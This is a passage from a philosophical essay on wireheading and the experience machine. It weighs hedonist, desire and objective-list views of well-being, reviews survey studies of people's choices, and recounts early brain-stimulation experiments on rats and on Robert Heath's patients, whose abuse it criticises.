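Desire theorists usually regard Nozick's experience machine as a problem for hedonism but not for their own view. In *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, Lowe and Stenberg (2017) argue that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also one for desire theories. Some people want to plug in, and desire theorists have to agree with hedonists that these people would have a better life in the machine. This will not satisfy anyone who thinks that life in the machine is bad for whoever lives it.

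Objective-list theorists can say that the tank is bad for everyone, but they have to tell contented people that their lives are going badly for reasons those people don't recognise. They also need to defend the items on the list. A reader of one of Crisp's essays asked what piece of knowledge could be valuable enough to make up for a severe migraine, and couldn't think of one. If pleasure and pain always outweigh knowledge when they conflict with it, adding knowledge to the list makes little practical difference.

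It is also unclear how much an experience machine takes away. In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp imagines one that connects its users to a single virtual world, where they make friends with one another and can climb a virtual Kilimanjaro that takes as much planning, skill and decision-making as the real mountain. Crisp argues that such friendships and achievements may be just as valuable as ordinary ones, and that the important question, in both real and virtual worlds, is which goods exist besides pleasure. If so, the electrode is a much better test than a shared simulation, because a person who receives only pleasure has none of these other goods.

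### The joy of discovery in a pill

In "Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)" (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who had predicted pills that would simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Stock thought real research could not compete with them. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would never take one, which seemed to surprise Stock.

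Yudkowsky argues that happiness can follow from an action without being the only reason for it. Even if happiness were the most important part of every decision, all value would come down to happiness only if nothing else ever counted. Yet he doesn't think that value lies entirely outside the mind. He would not value beautiful pictures on a screensaver running in a closed room where nobody ever saw them. In his view, the full value of science needs both a genuine discovery and a person who takes joy in it, so it is missing when a researcher gets the joy from Stock's pill without discovering anything, or is too depressed to care about a breakthrough.

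One reader replied that a person could coherently refuse the pill and still be better off taking it. That is a good objection if Yudkowsky meant to show what is good for people. But he was mostly describing what he aims at, and a person can aim at something other than their own good.

Luke Muehlhauser's *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011) similarly argues, using neuroscience, that people desire more than pleasure. He first offers people a machine that would give them maximal pleasure for an abnormally long life, while they travelled through deep space too fast for anyone to interfere. Most say no. Because people can be mistaken about their own desires, he then turns to evidence that wanting and liking depend on partly separate brain systems. In one experiment, researchers gave very concentrated salt to rats that were short of salt for the first time in their lives. The rats' brains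 immediately showed signs of wanting it, although they had never found such strong salt pleasant.

The experiment is good evidence against the idea that animals only pursue what has pleased them, but it has little bearing on Nozick's machine. A salt-starved rat's craving is quite unlike a considered wish to have real friends, and a reader of Muehlhauser's essay pointed out that an improved machine could stimulate wanting as well as liking. In any case, hedonism about well-being is a theory of what is good for people, not of what motivates them, so pleasure could be the only thing that is good for people even if nobody desired it.

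The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a more modest claim, that it is reasonable to care about contact with reality for its own sake, though nobody has to. Suppose you want to learn the history of Rome, and someone offers you a more entertaining fake history and a button that will make you believe it. You can turn down the offer just because you want to know what happened in Rome. Carlsmith doesn't think you first have to show that knowing would increase your well-being.

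Carlsmith also thinks that most versions of the experience machine leave out the most important details, such as whether the other people in it are conscious and how badly the user misunderstands even the simulated world. One of his examples is a physicist who joyfully tries to work out the laws of a simulation while the machine gives her data that are fake even within the simulation and makes her reason badly about them. He is troubled that she is alone and deluded, but not that her world runs on a computer.

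In Carlsmith's preferred version, you learn that you have always lived in a machine like this, with nobody else in it. You can stay and forget what you learned, or leave for good, for a life with real people and somewhat less pleasure. Carlsmith would usually leave, but he hesitates when he imagines real life feeling drab and exhausting. A reader objected that many people would leave such a machine just to get their own reasoning back, and Carlsmith agreed that the case did not need the mental interference.

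### What people say they would choose

All these writers are reporting their own reactions or guessing at other people's. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested some of the guesses by reversing Nozick's question and asking people to imagine learning that they were already in a machine. The participants were undergraduates with no previous exposure to philosophy, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education, and 24 of them answered each version. In the wording that *A Response to Experience Machine* (2022) quotes, the operators apologise for having connected the wrong person. The student can either stay and have the conversation erased from memory or "go back to your real life". In one version, that life is in a maximum-security prison in West Virginia. In another, the student is a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

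*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports an August 2012 survey of first-year philosophy and marketing students. Some read Nozick's original story. Others read about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and has had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. Boris must now choose the machine or reality for the rest of his life, and he will not remember choosing. The students had to say what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on his family and society.

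Other researchers changed different parts of the thought experiment. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared the machine with a pill that gives pleasant experiences. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) gave 81 people recruited online a version in which a character named Boris would be equally happy in or out of the machine. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked 140 Americans about a machine for themselves, then asked another 101 to imagine that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

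| Survey | Choice | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or go to prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or be a rich artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, 2012 | Nozick's original machine | 16% |
| Weijers, 2012 | Boris, much happier in the machine | 55% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 10% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A machine | 29% |
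| Hindriks and Douven | A pill | 53% |
| Weijers, 2018 | A machine for oneself | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | The same, with family and friends in their own machines | 68% |

The prison result gets the most attention but is the least informative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 13 percent chose reality once De Brigard had reversed the question, but doesn't mention that reality in this case meant life in prison. People can value reality a good deal and still not want to spend their lives in a cell. The Monaco result is stranger, because the students who stayed gave up both reality and a very pleasant life. Neither hedonism nor a love of reality explains their choice. De Brigard attributes it to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. If that bias makes people stay in the machine, it could also make them refuse to enter Nozick's, which would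 undermine premise 3.

With only 24 people, though, a result of 50 percent is compatible with a true figure of about 30 to 70 percent. Rowland notes that reversing the question reverses the bias instead of removing it, because the machine is now the status quo. Carlsmith adds that people who learn that their life of stale toast and tax forms was designed for pleasure may reasonably conclude that the real world is terrible. Larger surveys have at least produced similar answers. When De Brigard stressed that life outside would be quite unlike the student's life so far, 59 percent stayed. Basil Smith got 71 percent with a similar question in a more varied sample from two countries.

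Weijers's results with students give a better idea of why people accept or refuse Nozick's machine. Of those who refused, 34 percent gave reasons that ignored the terms of the story, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Acceptance rose by 16 percentage points when Weijers rewrote the story to remove such distractions. It rose by another 12 when students chose for a stranger, and by another 12 when the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine. It took several changes to produce a small majority for the machine, and only the last directly addressed people's preference for the status quo. Weijers concluded that the improved story gives no strong evidence for or against theories like hedonism.

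Even a majority for the machine doesn't refute Nozick, because someone can value reality in itself and still choose the machine. Suppose the machine offers Boris 10 units of pleasure and reality offers 6. A student will choose reality only if they think contact with it is worth more than 4 units in itself, so a student who values it at 3 chooses the machine. Rowland suggests that many people are like this student, and value reality but value pleasure more.

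In Rowland's own survey the two lives are equally pleasant, so any positive value of *r* is enough to favor reality. More than 90 percent of participants chose reality, but this result is weaker than it looks. Someone who is 95 percent sure that only pleasure matters, and sees a 5 percent chance that reality is worth 20 units, still expects to gain 1 unit by choosing reality and gives up no pleasure. Philosophers call this the freebie problem. Rowland also gave participants no way to say that the lives were equally good. He replies that he asked them to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference. That addresses the missing option, but the freebie problem remains. A better survey would vary the difference in pleasure and find the point at which people switch.

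Weijers's later survey supports a different explanation of the status quo effect. Plugging in usually means leaving everyone you know, and so does leaving the machine in De Brigard's stories. Acceptance rose by 26 points when family and friends had already gone. This is consistent with the view that people value reality, because the machine also offered enhanced copies of those same family and friends. People who stayed out while the originals were still around apparently wanted the originals, even though the copies would have been better company. Nozick said this is one of the things people want, though these respondents may have been thinking of their duties despite the instruction to ignore them.

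The pill is a different test, because people who take it still see the world as it is. They would feel good whatever happened, which makes them more like wireheads than like people in a tank. About half said they would take it. By contrast, a survey at a Chinese university (Inglis 2021, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy) described a world where every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives a constant heroin-like high and nothing else. Only 5.3 percent called it a good future. But Inglis asked about the fate of the whole world, so people may have judged it morally instead of considering what would be good for each individual.

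Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports evidence that philosophers are not better placed than other people to answer such questions. Their answers to different versions of the thought experiment were inconsistent, and only slightly less so than other people's. Some philosophers also ignored the terms of the story, for example by saying that they couldn't abandon a husband and son.

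### Can a survey show what is good?

Even if every survey had found 84 percent in favour of reality, that wouldn't show that reality is good for people. Baber (2008), in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, goes further and argues that Nozick's question is relevant only to someone who already holds a desire theory, because what people would choose bears on what is good for them only if such a theory is true. The answers therefore can't support that theory or any other.

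This seems too strong. A jury's verdict is evidence of guilt although it doesn't make anyone guilty, and a widespread preference could likewise be evidence of value. But a verdict is much weaker evidence once we learn that the jurors misheard the testimony, and the surveys suggest that many people who refused the machine had misunderstood the offer or were swayed by its wording. This weakens the argument against hedonism but doesn't support hedonism. A desire theorist can use the results more directly, since on that theory the machine would be good for some respondents and bad for others.

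What people say may also differ from what they would do. One reader of Muehlhauser's essay, thinking of the pull of *World of Warcraft*, predicted that the streets would empty if experience machines were available to anyone. De Brigard (2025) points to Second Life, a virtual world in which users find meaning and fulfilment, in *Reality Doesn't Matter*. These examples are limited evidence that people would choose an experience machine, because the other players are real people and someone who logs in for the evening has not given up everything else for good.

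### Whose desires count after a change?

The most serious difficulty for the desire theory is that people's desires can change. Suppose a musician wants to finish an album and stay close to her sister. A surgeon then implants an electrode in her brain, and from then on she wants only the current, which she gets. Her new life is bad judged by her earlier desires but good judged by the ones she has now.

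*The Desire Machine* (Forrester, 2024) describes a machine that performs minor brain surgery to make people want everything that actually happens. They go home to the same world, satisfied, and sink into lethargy because they no longer want to change anything. Unlike Nozick's machine, which makes people's experiences fit their desires, this one changes the desires to fit the world. A desire theorist can reject Nozick's machine because it doesn't really satisfy the desires of the person in it, but that objection doesn't apply to Forrester's machine, which does satisfy people's desires.

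One answer is to judge a change by the desires a person has beforehand. This protects the musician, and it is roughly Yudkowsky's position when he says he would refuse a simulated world even if a pill could make him forget he had entered it. But it would count nearly every change as bad, because people who lose a desire usually stop working to satisfy it. In Forrester's example, children who want to be astronauts would be making a mistake by growing up to want something else.

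If we judge by the desires people have afterwards, both growing up and the electrode are acceptable. Suppose the musician's desire to finish the album has a strength of 8 and her desire to stay close to her sister has a strength of 6. Without the operation she would satisfy both, for a total of 14. If the surgeon gives her a desire for current with a strength of 10, she is worse off, but if its strength is 20, she is better off. The theory sets no limit on how strong a desire the surgeon may install. Lowe and Stenberg raise the related question of whether someone who accepts a desire theory should try, without surgery, to form a desire to plug in.

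Some desire theorists require a change in a person's desires to fit coherently with the desires she already has. The operation on the musician would fail this test, because wanting nothing but current doesn't develop naturally from wanting to make music. Forrester objects that an adult's desires aren't a coherent extension of a five-year-old's either. Coherence is also too easy to achieve, since a person with no desires is perfectly coherent. And even if the test shows that the musician ought not to have the operation, it doesn't show that her life afterwards goes badly, because all her new desires are satisfied.

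Forrester's own solution is to count some desires for more than others. On his account, a desire is fitting when its object is desirable, just as fear is fitting when its object is dangerous. The more fitting a satisfied desire is, the more it adds to well-being. If the musician's desires for her album and her sister count in full and her desire for current counts for a tenth, the ordinary life scores 14 and the wired life only 2, even with the current at full strength. The standard can differ between individuals. For example, Forrester says it is fitting for a dog to want dog food, but not for him to want it.

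The conclusion here depends entirely on the weights, which don't come from the musician's desires. Forrester accepts that, on this view, a person's good doesn't depend only on what that person wants. Heinisch's definition of wireheading had the same gap, since it relied on a "true utility" that somebody else had to specify.

An objective-list theorist can say that the musician's sister's company was good for her and that she lost it after the operation, without having to choose between her old desires and her new ones. But the same reasoning could be used to dismiss people who have adapted well to a change they didn't choose. Someone who loses the use of their legs may stop wanting to climb mountains and come to want other things, and it would be arrogant to tell them that their new satisfactions count for less. A list theorist can reply that this person still has friends, work and plenty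 to learn, while the musician has only the current. But the musician no longer wants any of those things, so she won't see their absence as a loss.

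## The hedonist view that felt pleasure cannot be counterfeit

According to hedonists, the operation was good for the musician if the current gives her more pleasure over her lifetime than her album and her sister would have given her, and no extra pain. She has lost her music and her sister, but on this view they were good for her only because of the pleasure they brought. They also hold that pleasure cannot be counterfeit, because whatever feels exactly like pleasure is pleasure and has everything that makes pleasure worth having.

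### Why the cause of a pleasure doesn't matter

Crisp defines hedonism as the view that pleasure is the only thing good for any being, and that it is good only because it is pleasant. The second claim rules out counterfeit pleasure. Someone who thought pleasure was good because it signals nourishment, or because people want it, would have a reason to discount pleasures that signal nothing or that nobody wants. A hedonist has no such reason, because an electrode can make an experience pleasant just as eating a pear can.

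Hedonists disagree about what pleasantness is. Eating well, walking in the country and listening to music don't seem to share any sensation. Crisp's workshop paper *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003) concluded that a pleasant experience is one that a person wants, while having it, because of how it feels. Someone enjoying a whiff of perfume wants the whiff they are having, even if another minute of it would make them sick. A later version, published under the same title (Crisp 2006), instead defends the view that enjoyment has a "feeling tone" of its own.

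Crisp imagines an angel who offers a soul either the life of the composer Haydn or the life of an oyster, which feels like floating very drunk in a warm bath and can last as long as the soul likes. A hedonist can say that Haydn's enjoyments are so much better that no length of oyster life would make up for losing them. But suppose the angel also gives the soul overwhelming desires for oyster pleasures. On his earlier account, in 2003, Crisp accepted that the oyster's life would then be better for whoever lived it. This matters for wireheading because the angel has changed the soul in roughly the way the surgeon changed the musician.

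In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) argues that only feelings count. He relies on what he calls the experience requirement, the claim that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what that being's experiences are like. He argues that if fame could benefit people without affecting their experiences, it could benefit them after they had died. But van Gogh became enormously famous after his death, and his life was still an unfortunate one, so Bramble concludes that this fame did him no good. One could answer that it did him a little good, but too little to make up for so much misery. Bramble admits this is possible but can't think of a principled reason why benefits after death should always be small.

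### Pain that signals nothing

David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, has a more direct argument. In a collection of forum posts, Pearce's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), he points out that felt pain and nociception, the nervous system's detection of damage, can each occur without the other. People with damaged nerves can be in agony that tells them nothing about any injury, and it is no less terrible for that. Pearce asks why bliss that signals nothing should be any less good. Set out in steps, the argument is:

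1. Nerve-damage pain signals nothing, and it is as bad as an equally intense pain from an injury.
2. So the badness of pain does not depend on what it signals.
3. Pleasure is like pain in this respect.
4. So the goodness of pleasure does not depend on what it signals.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. Chronic pain also disrupts sleep and work, but a single minute of it is bad even if it has no other effects. Premise 3 is more open to doubt. Suppose a hospital mistakenly tells a father that his daughter has died, and corrects the error an hour later. That hour was as bad as any hour of grief. Now suppose it tells another father, whose daughter has died, that she has recovered. Few people would call his hour of joy good, so false joy seems to count for less than false grief.

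But the symmetry holds up better than it first appears to, because much of what is wrong with the second father's hour comes after it. If he had died in his sleep that night without learning the truth, his relatives might well be glad that he had been happy at the end. His daughter's death is terrible, but it was already terrible before the phone rang, and his joy did not make it worse.

Someone who thinks of pleasure as a signal can give a better answer by separating falsity from badness. On theories that treat valence as a kind of description, a phantom pain in a missing foot is false and still bad to have. The pleasure from an electrode could likewise be false and still good to have. The problem with false pleasure would then be what it leads people to do. Similarly, a patient whose appendicitis doesn't hurt is spared something bad but is also in danger. This answer keeps the practical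 warnings about drugs and candy but gives up Socrates' claim in the *Philebus* that falsity is what makes a pleasure bad.

Even if Pearce's argument succeeds, it does not establish hedonism. An objective-list theorist who counts pleasure as one good among several can accept all four steps and still think the wirehead lacks friends and knowledge.

### Explaining away the refusal

To rule out these other goods, hedonists need to address the widespread feeling that life in Nozick's machine would be bad. They can point out that answers in the surveys shift with the wording, and some also try to explain where the feeling comes from.

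*In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein, 2000) gives the fullest explanation. Desires that lead to happiness tend to grow stronger, and people eventually want what they desire for its own sake. A student might take up philosophy because it is enjoyable and later carry on for a while even when it isn't. Similarly, people repeatedly find that being deceived leads to suffering, so they come to want the truth for its own sake. The desire for happiness weakens, because people who aim only at happiness usually fail to find it. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick called this the paradox of hedonism. People therefore become strongly attached to reality, which serves them well except in the machine, where deception never hurts and aiming at happiness works.

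Silverstein then argues that the best explanation for why all our desires point back to happiness is that only happiness is good in itself for us. That doesn't follow. Children may learn arithmetic because their teachers praise them for it, but this doesn't show that arithmetic is good only for earning praise.

Crisp instead offers an evolutionary explanation of why we value authenticity and accomplishment. People who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and hunters who cared about achievement would have gained more food and higher status. Fletcher's *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution* (2007) reconstructs the argument and quotes Crisp as claiming only that it throws the value of accomplishment and authenticity "into some doubt". That caution is justified, because natural selection also explains why people value pleasure. Crisp had answered this objection in 2003 by arguing that all human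 beings have sought pleasure, whereas some cultures have cared little for individual achievement. But we would expect evolved creatures to seek pleasure everywhere, whether or not it was good for them.

Bramble is a hedonist, but he is not satisfied with these explanations either. In his survey article *The Experience Machine* (2016), he asks how wanting contact with reality for oneself would make a person feel that it is good for strangers too. He also asks which intuitions about well-being would remain if we discarded all those with a suspicious origin. He offers himself as a counterexample, since he finds it highly intuitive that plugging in would not be best for a person, yet doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake.

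A more cautious explanation is that people can't set aside their ordinary worries when a philosopher tells them to. Rawlette (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us*, argues that the story has to include concrete details that would make a hedonist's practical reasons for refusing irrelevant, rather than just stipulate that they don't apply. Our feelings about the machine may then become less negative. Weijers later found something similar when he removed distractions from the story. This explanation weakens the evidence against hedonism without assuming anything about the origin of human values, but it isn't evidence that hedonism is true.

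### Knowing pleasure from the inside

Some hedonists think they can supply that evidence. Sinhababu's *The epistemic argument for hedonism* begins with how much people disagree about morality. In the *Odyssey*, for example, Odysseus's son Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with the suitors, and the poem treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. When people disagree about a moral question, at least one side is wrong, so widespread disagreement means widespread error. Sinhababu concludes that we should keep only moral beliefs that come from a reliable process.

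Sinhababu thinks only one process gives us reliable beliefs about value. It is phenomenal introspection, which means looking inward at what an experience is like. Just as people looking at a lemon can notice that their experience of yellow is bright, people enjoying themselves can notice that their experience is good. Sinhababu reports that when he occasionally doubts this, he eats or drinks something tasty and is convinced again. He argues that evolution doesn't undermine the belief, because animals that couldn't tell what they were experiencing would have formed useless beliefs about their surroundings and died. Selection therefore made introspection reliable, and our knowledge that pleasure is good is a by-product. He claims to have shown that we have no good grounds for believing in other values, not to have refuted them.

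Sharon Hewitt Rawlette holds the related view that all good experiences share a felt quality that we can accurately describe only as goodness, and that our concept of goodness comes from it. In *Introspective hedonism*, Pablo uses the title phrase for the general position that introspection can directly reveal the value of pleasure and pain.

Carlsmith thinks this is a bad argument, and so muddled that it may not contain a clear position to reject. One worry is that pleasure might only seem good. A defender can reply that experiences have no gap between seeming and being, since an experience of red just is the way it seems. But introspection may reveal only that pleasure *feels* good, which everyone already accepts, including people who think the electrode is worthless. Similarly, the experience of a lemon is bright in the sense that this is how yellow looks, but it doesn't follow that the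 experience could light up a room. The hedonist needs a further argument to get from how pleasure feels to what anyone has reason to pursue. Sinhababu offers one, based on the idea that feelings such as hope and delight represent moral value by sharing the pleasant character of what they represent, but he leaves its full defence for another time.

The argument is also hard to combine with other defences of hedonism. The philosopher Fred Feldman says that the warm drowsiness of sunbathing feels nothing like the cold shock of a beer on a hot day, so there is no common feeling of pleasure. Bramble replies that people are often wrong about their own experience. He borrows an example from Daniel Haybron, in which someone stops noticing the whine of a faulty refrigerator and realises only when it ends that it had been giving them a headache. This reply may save the common feeling, but only by making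 introspection less trustworthy, and Sinhababu's argument relies on introspection. Sinhababu answers that even Eric Schwitzgebel, a leading sceptic about introspection, concedes that people can tell whether they are in serious pain. That is a good answer for severe pain, but it is less convincing for a goodness that sunbathing and drinking beer supposedly share.

### What hedonists have against the electrode

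Few hedonists recommend crude wireheading, mostly because of doubts about how much pleasure it would yield in the long run. Andrés Gómez Emilsson's *Wireheading Done Right* begins with tolerance. Each dose of a euphoric drug works less well than the last, and withdrawal brings on the opposite state, such as anxiety after too much calm or low mood after too much excitement. Gómez Emilsson thinks electrical stimulation probably avoids this, although it is disputed whether it gives pleasure at all. Some people who use it neglect food, sleep and their children.

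Intense excitement also narrows people's lives. According to Gómez Emilsson, people on methamphetamine often repeat one pleasant task for tens of hours. On the drug, a woman who normally saves for her retirement in 2059 may be unable to identify with anyone but the person she will be over the next few hours.

Bramble objects to narrowness even when it does no harm. He claims that a pleasure which brings nothing new in quality adds nothing in itself to how well a whole life goes, though it may help by keeping a person going. By this standard, fifty years of identical bliss are worth little more than an afternoon of it. This would explain why the wirehead's life seems so poor, but Bramble treats pain the same way, which is a serious problem for his view. A second year of exactly the same agony would add nothing in itself to the badness of a life, and people with nerve damage would find that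 hard to believe.

A pleasure can be good for the person who feels it and still harm other people more than it benefits that person. Pearce gives the example of an electrode that makes everything seem funny, even one's own child drowning. He adds that the amused parent has *misrepresented* what the child is going through. So although Pearce defends functionless bliss, he accepts that pleasure can distort a person's picture of the world, which is close to the signal view.

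Pearce's alternative is to raise people's moods, probably by genetic means, while leaving them responsive to events. The invented numbers below show the difference between this and constant bliss:

| Event | Ordinary mood | Raised but responsive | Constant bliss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toothache | −4 | 6 | 15 |
| Uneventful day | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Visit from a friend | 5 | 15 | 15 |

Someone in the middle column still gains the same 4 points from going to the dentist that people gain now, and still has a reason to see friends. They can also keep most of their present projects, which answers much of Nozick's complaint. It is unclear whether a drop from 10 to 6 would get people to the dentist as reliably as pain does.

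It is harder to explain why a hedonist should prefer the middle column to constant bliss. If machines or other people looked after everyone's teeth, constant bliss would contain more pleasure. Pearce says that classical utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, apparently requires filling the reachable universe with "hedonium", meaning matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. People who care mainly about preventing suffering or satisfying preferences would have no such duty. He offers raised moods as a compromise that all these groups might accept. The compromise is attractive, but pleasure alone doesn't justify it.

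Gómez Emilsson proposes that people keep moving between three kinds of euphoria. Fast euphoria is the energy of exercise or stimulants, slow euphoria is deep relaxation, and spiritual euphoria comes with a changed sense of the big picture. He would re-engineer the brain so that each kind gradually loses its appeal and makes the next one easier to reach. His imaginary wireheads, Leona and Link, are full of drive in the morning, wildly creative in the afternoon and blissfully relaxed at night, and they never crave more of what they have just had.

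His main reason for this design is economic. Wireheads who got stuck in one kind of bliss would lose out to what he calls pure replicators, intelligent beings that put all their effort into surviving and multiplying and don't care how anyone feels. He therefore wants wireheads to understand their surroundings accurately and to produce information that others will pay for. There is little evidence that such a cycle is possible. He studied data from hundreds of thousands of social network users, who chose their moods from 176 words, and found that "blessed", "blissful" and "loved" predicted unusually long stretches of good feeling. But nobody has shown how to engineer a cycle of such moods with no comedown.

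### Discounting pleasure in falsehoods

A hedonist who still feels that plugging into Nozick's experience machine would be a bad choice could revise the theory. Feldman worked out how in his 2004 book *Pleasure and the Good Life*. He thinks of pleasure as an attitude, rather like belief, that a person takes towards a state of affairs, so we can ask whether that state of affairs is real. On what he calls truth-adjusted hedonism, a pleasure adds more to a person's well-being if it is pleasure in something true.

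Feldman retells the philosopher Shelly Kagan's example of a businessman who is happy because he thinks his colleagues respect him and his family loves him, when they all despise him. Suppose he has 100 units of pleasure, 80 of them from false beliefs, and these false pleasures count a tenth as much as true ones. His life then scores 20 + 8 = 28. A man who feels the same but is really respected and loved scores 100.

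Whether truth-adjusted hedonism is still hedonism depends on what the term excludes. Feldman points out that every basic bearer of value in the theory is still a pleasure or a pain. The review *Pleasure and the Good Life*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, replies that the theory has abandoned hedonism's guiding idea, that a life gets better only by containing more pleasure or less pain. The reviewer's argument is stronger, because the two men in the example have equal amounts of pleasure, and the 72-unit difference between them comes entirely from facts about their families and colleagues. The theory also doesn't meet Crisp's definition of hedonism, on which pleasantness alone makes pleasure good.

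The theory also gives little reason to object to wireheading. On Feldman's account, enjoying a sensation means taking pleasure in the fact that one is having it. A wirehead who knows about the electrode and enjoys the sensation is taking pleasure in a fact, so the theory doesn't discount that pleasure. Pain is a harder problem for the theory. If it also discounts pain about things that aren't true, then it implies that the father who wrongly believed for an hour that his daughter was dead hardly suffered during that hour. If it discounts only pleasure, its defenders need to explain the difference, and Pearce's argument from nerve pain suggests that this will be difficult.

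Feldman doesn't think hedonists need the adjustment. According to the review, he suspects that people who object to false pleasures are looking at the businessman's life from the outside when they should imagine it from the inside.

### Two lives that feel the same

Crisp's comparison of a novelist with a woman in a machine is the hardest case for this reply, because the two have identical experiences. In the 2003 version, scientists copy the novelist's experiences and replay them to the other woman, who has been in the machine since birth. Hedonists must call the two lives equally good, and Crisp admits that most of us will recoil from this conclusion.

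Bramble questions whether the case is coherent. He is tempted to say that if there is only one stream of experience, there is only one person. He prefers to imagine a machine that works out what you would have experienced outside it and gives you exactly that. Plugging in seems to him no worse than staying out, though he accepts that not everyone will agree. He also doubts that the businessman's family could hide their contempt for years without spoiling his experience, because real love shows in countless small gestures. That may well be true of families, but it changes the example, which stipulates that the businessman feels the same either way.

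Crisp's most interesting answer is to imagine a third life, in which a woman also writes a great novel and makes discoveries but takes no pleasure in anything. It is hard to see how this life is good for *her*. Crisp suggests that if achievement and knowledge were good in themselves, they ought to be worth something to her even without pleasure.

This doesn't settle the matter, because reality might add to the value of pleasure without having any value alone. Let *p* be the pleasure in a life, let *t* be 1 if the life is real and 0 if it isn't, and suppose that well-being is *p* × (1 + *t*/2). With *p* = 10, the novelist scores 15 and her copy scores 10. The joyless novelist scores 0, as Crisp says she should. So a person can agree with him about the joyless life and still deny that the other two lives are equally good.

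Bramble has a reply to theories of this kind. Suppose the novelist's friends secretly stop caring about her but, by chance, this never changes anything she experiences. If the friendships were part of what made her life real, the formula implies that she is now worse off. Bramble thinks that is impossible because of the experience requirement. Someone who thinks the businessman's life got worse on the day his wife stopped loving him will see no reason to accept that requirement.

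## Whether brain stimulation and drugs give pleasure or only craving

Nearly everyone who argues about wireheading assumes the wirehead feels wonderful, rather than just having an urge to press the button again. Whether that is true depends on what the rats and patients felt, which is much harder to find out than how often they pressed the button.

### The lever and the food

James Olds and Peter Milner had planned to explore a region of the midbrain that controls sleep, Olds recalled in a 1956 *Scientific American* article excerpted on HedWeb's *James Olds* page. Researchers at Yale had recently found a site where stimulation made animals avoid whatever had triggered it. Olds gave a rat quarter-second bursts of current as it wandered around an enclosure. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received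 the last burst.

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, gave 15 rats a lever that sent a weak current through an electrode in the brain, with the electrode's position varying between rats. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the midline towards the front of the brain, spent 75 to 92 percent of the time pressing without a pause of more than 30 seconds. One pressed over 7,500 times in 12 hours. When the experimenters turned off the current, these rats soon almost stopped pressing. At some other sites, the current had little effect on pressing or discouraged it. A later survey of 76 points in the rat brain found 36 where rats would stimulate themselves repeatedly, 11 where they avoided stimulation, and 29 where it had no clear effect on motivation.

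The rats pressed the lever about as often as they would for natural rewards, and NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that Olds and Milner inferred the stimulation was rewarding in itself. This is right in the psychologist's sense of the word, in which a reward is anything that makes an animal repeat what it did to get it. But Olds called his 1956 article "Pleasure Centers in the Brain", and lever pressing doesn't show that the rats felt pleasure, because an animal can repeat an act without enjoying it much, as people do when they scratch mosquito bites.

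Some rats did press a bar for brain stimulation until they starved, as in the popular story, but this happened in an unusual experiment that limited their access to food. In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave hungry rats a single session of about an hour each day in which they could press one bar for food or another for brain stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour pressing for stimulation that they starved. A year earlier, Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer had let rats stimulate themselves around the clock for weeks with food always available. Those rats pressed a great deal, but they also ate, slept and kept up their weight.

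A rat with access to the lever and food all day can spend most of its time pressing and still have time to eat. If it has access for only one hour a day, it has to give up one for the other, and it cannot know that the food will be gone for the next 23 hours. The starvation therefore shows that the current could outcompete food at a particular moment, but not that stimulated rats lose interest in eating. It also doesn't show that the rats felt pleasure, because a strong craving would have the same effect.

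### What patients said

Unlike rats, people can describe how brain stimulation feels, and a few have. From 1950, the psychiatrist Robert Heath, at Tulane University in New Orleans, put electrodes deep in the brains of dozens of patients, most of whom had schizophrenia. In 1963 he described two men who could press buttons to stimulate different parts of their own brains.

One of them, who had narcolepsy, mostly chose the septal area. He said it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach it. He kept pressing, sometimes frantically, to get there, and ended up frustrated. The other man, who had epilepsy, most often pressed a button that stimulated part of his thalamus. It made him feel that he was about to recall a memory, but he could not quite grasp it. This annoyed him, and other buttons had felt better, but he kept trying to bring the memory into focus. If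 Heath had only counted presses, he would have concluded that this button gave the man the most pleasure.

Heath's best-known patient, B-19, appears in a 1972 paper by Charles Moan and Heath. In three-hour sessions he pressed the button as many as 1,500 times, and he protested when the researchers took the device away. Moan and Heath reported that he felt pleasure, warmth, sexual arousal and an almost overwhelming euphoria. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge points out that they never quote B-19 saying it felt nice, and suspects that the current mainly made him want more of it. That seems a weak reason to dismiss the word "euphoria", since doctors don't usually use it to describe restlessness alone.

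A better reason for caution is that Moan and Heath were using the stimulation to try to make B-19, who was gay, heterosexual. They showed him a pornographic film, and later hired a prostitute to have sex with him in the laboratory while they recorded his brain activity. He was a suicidal young man in their care, so he had a strong reason to tell them what they hoped to hear. Heath's other work was also abusive. Many of his subjects were psychiatric patients or prisoners who could not freely refuse, and his early operations caused infections and seizures.

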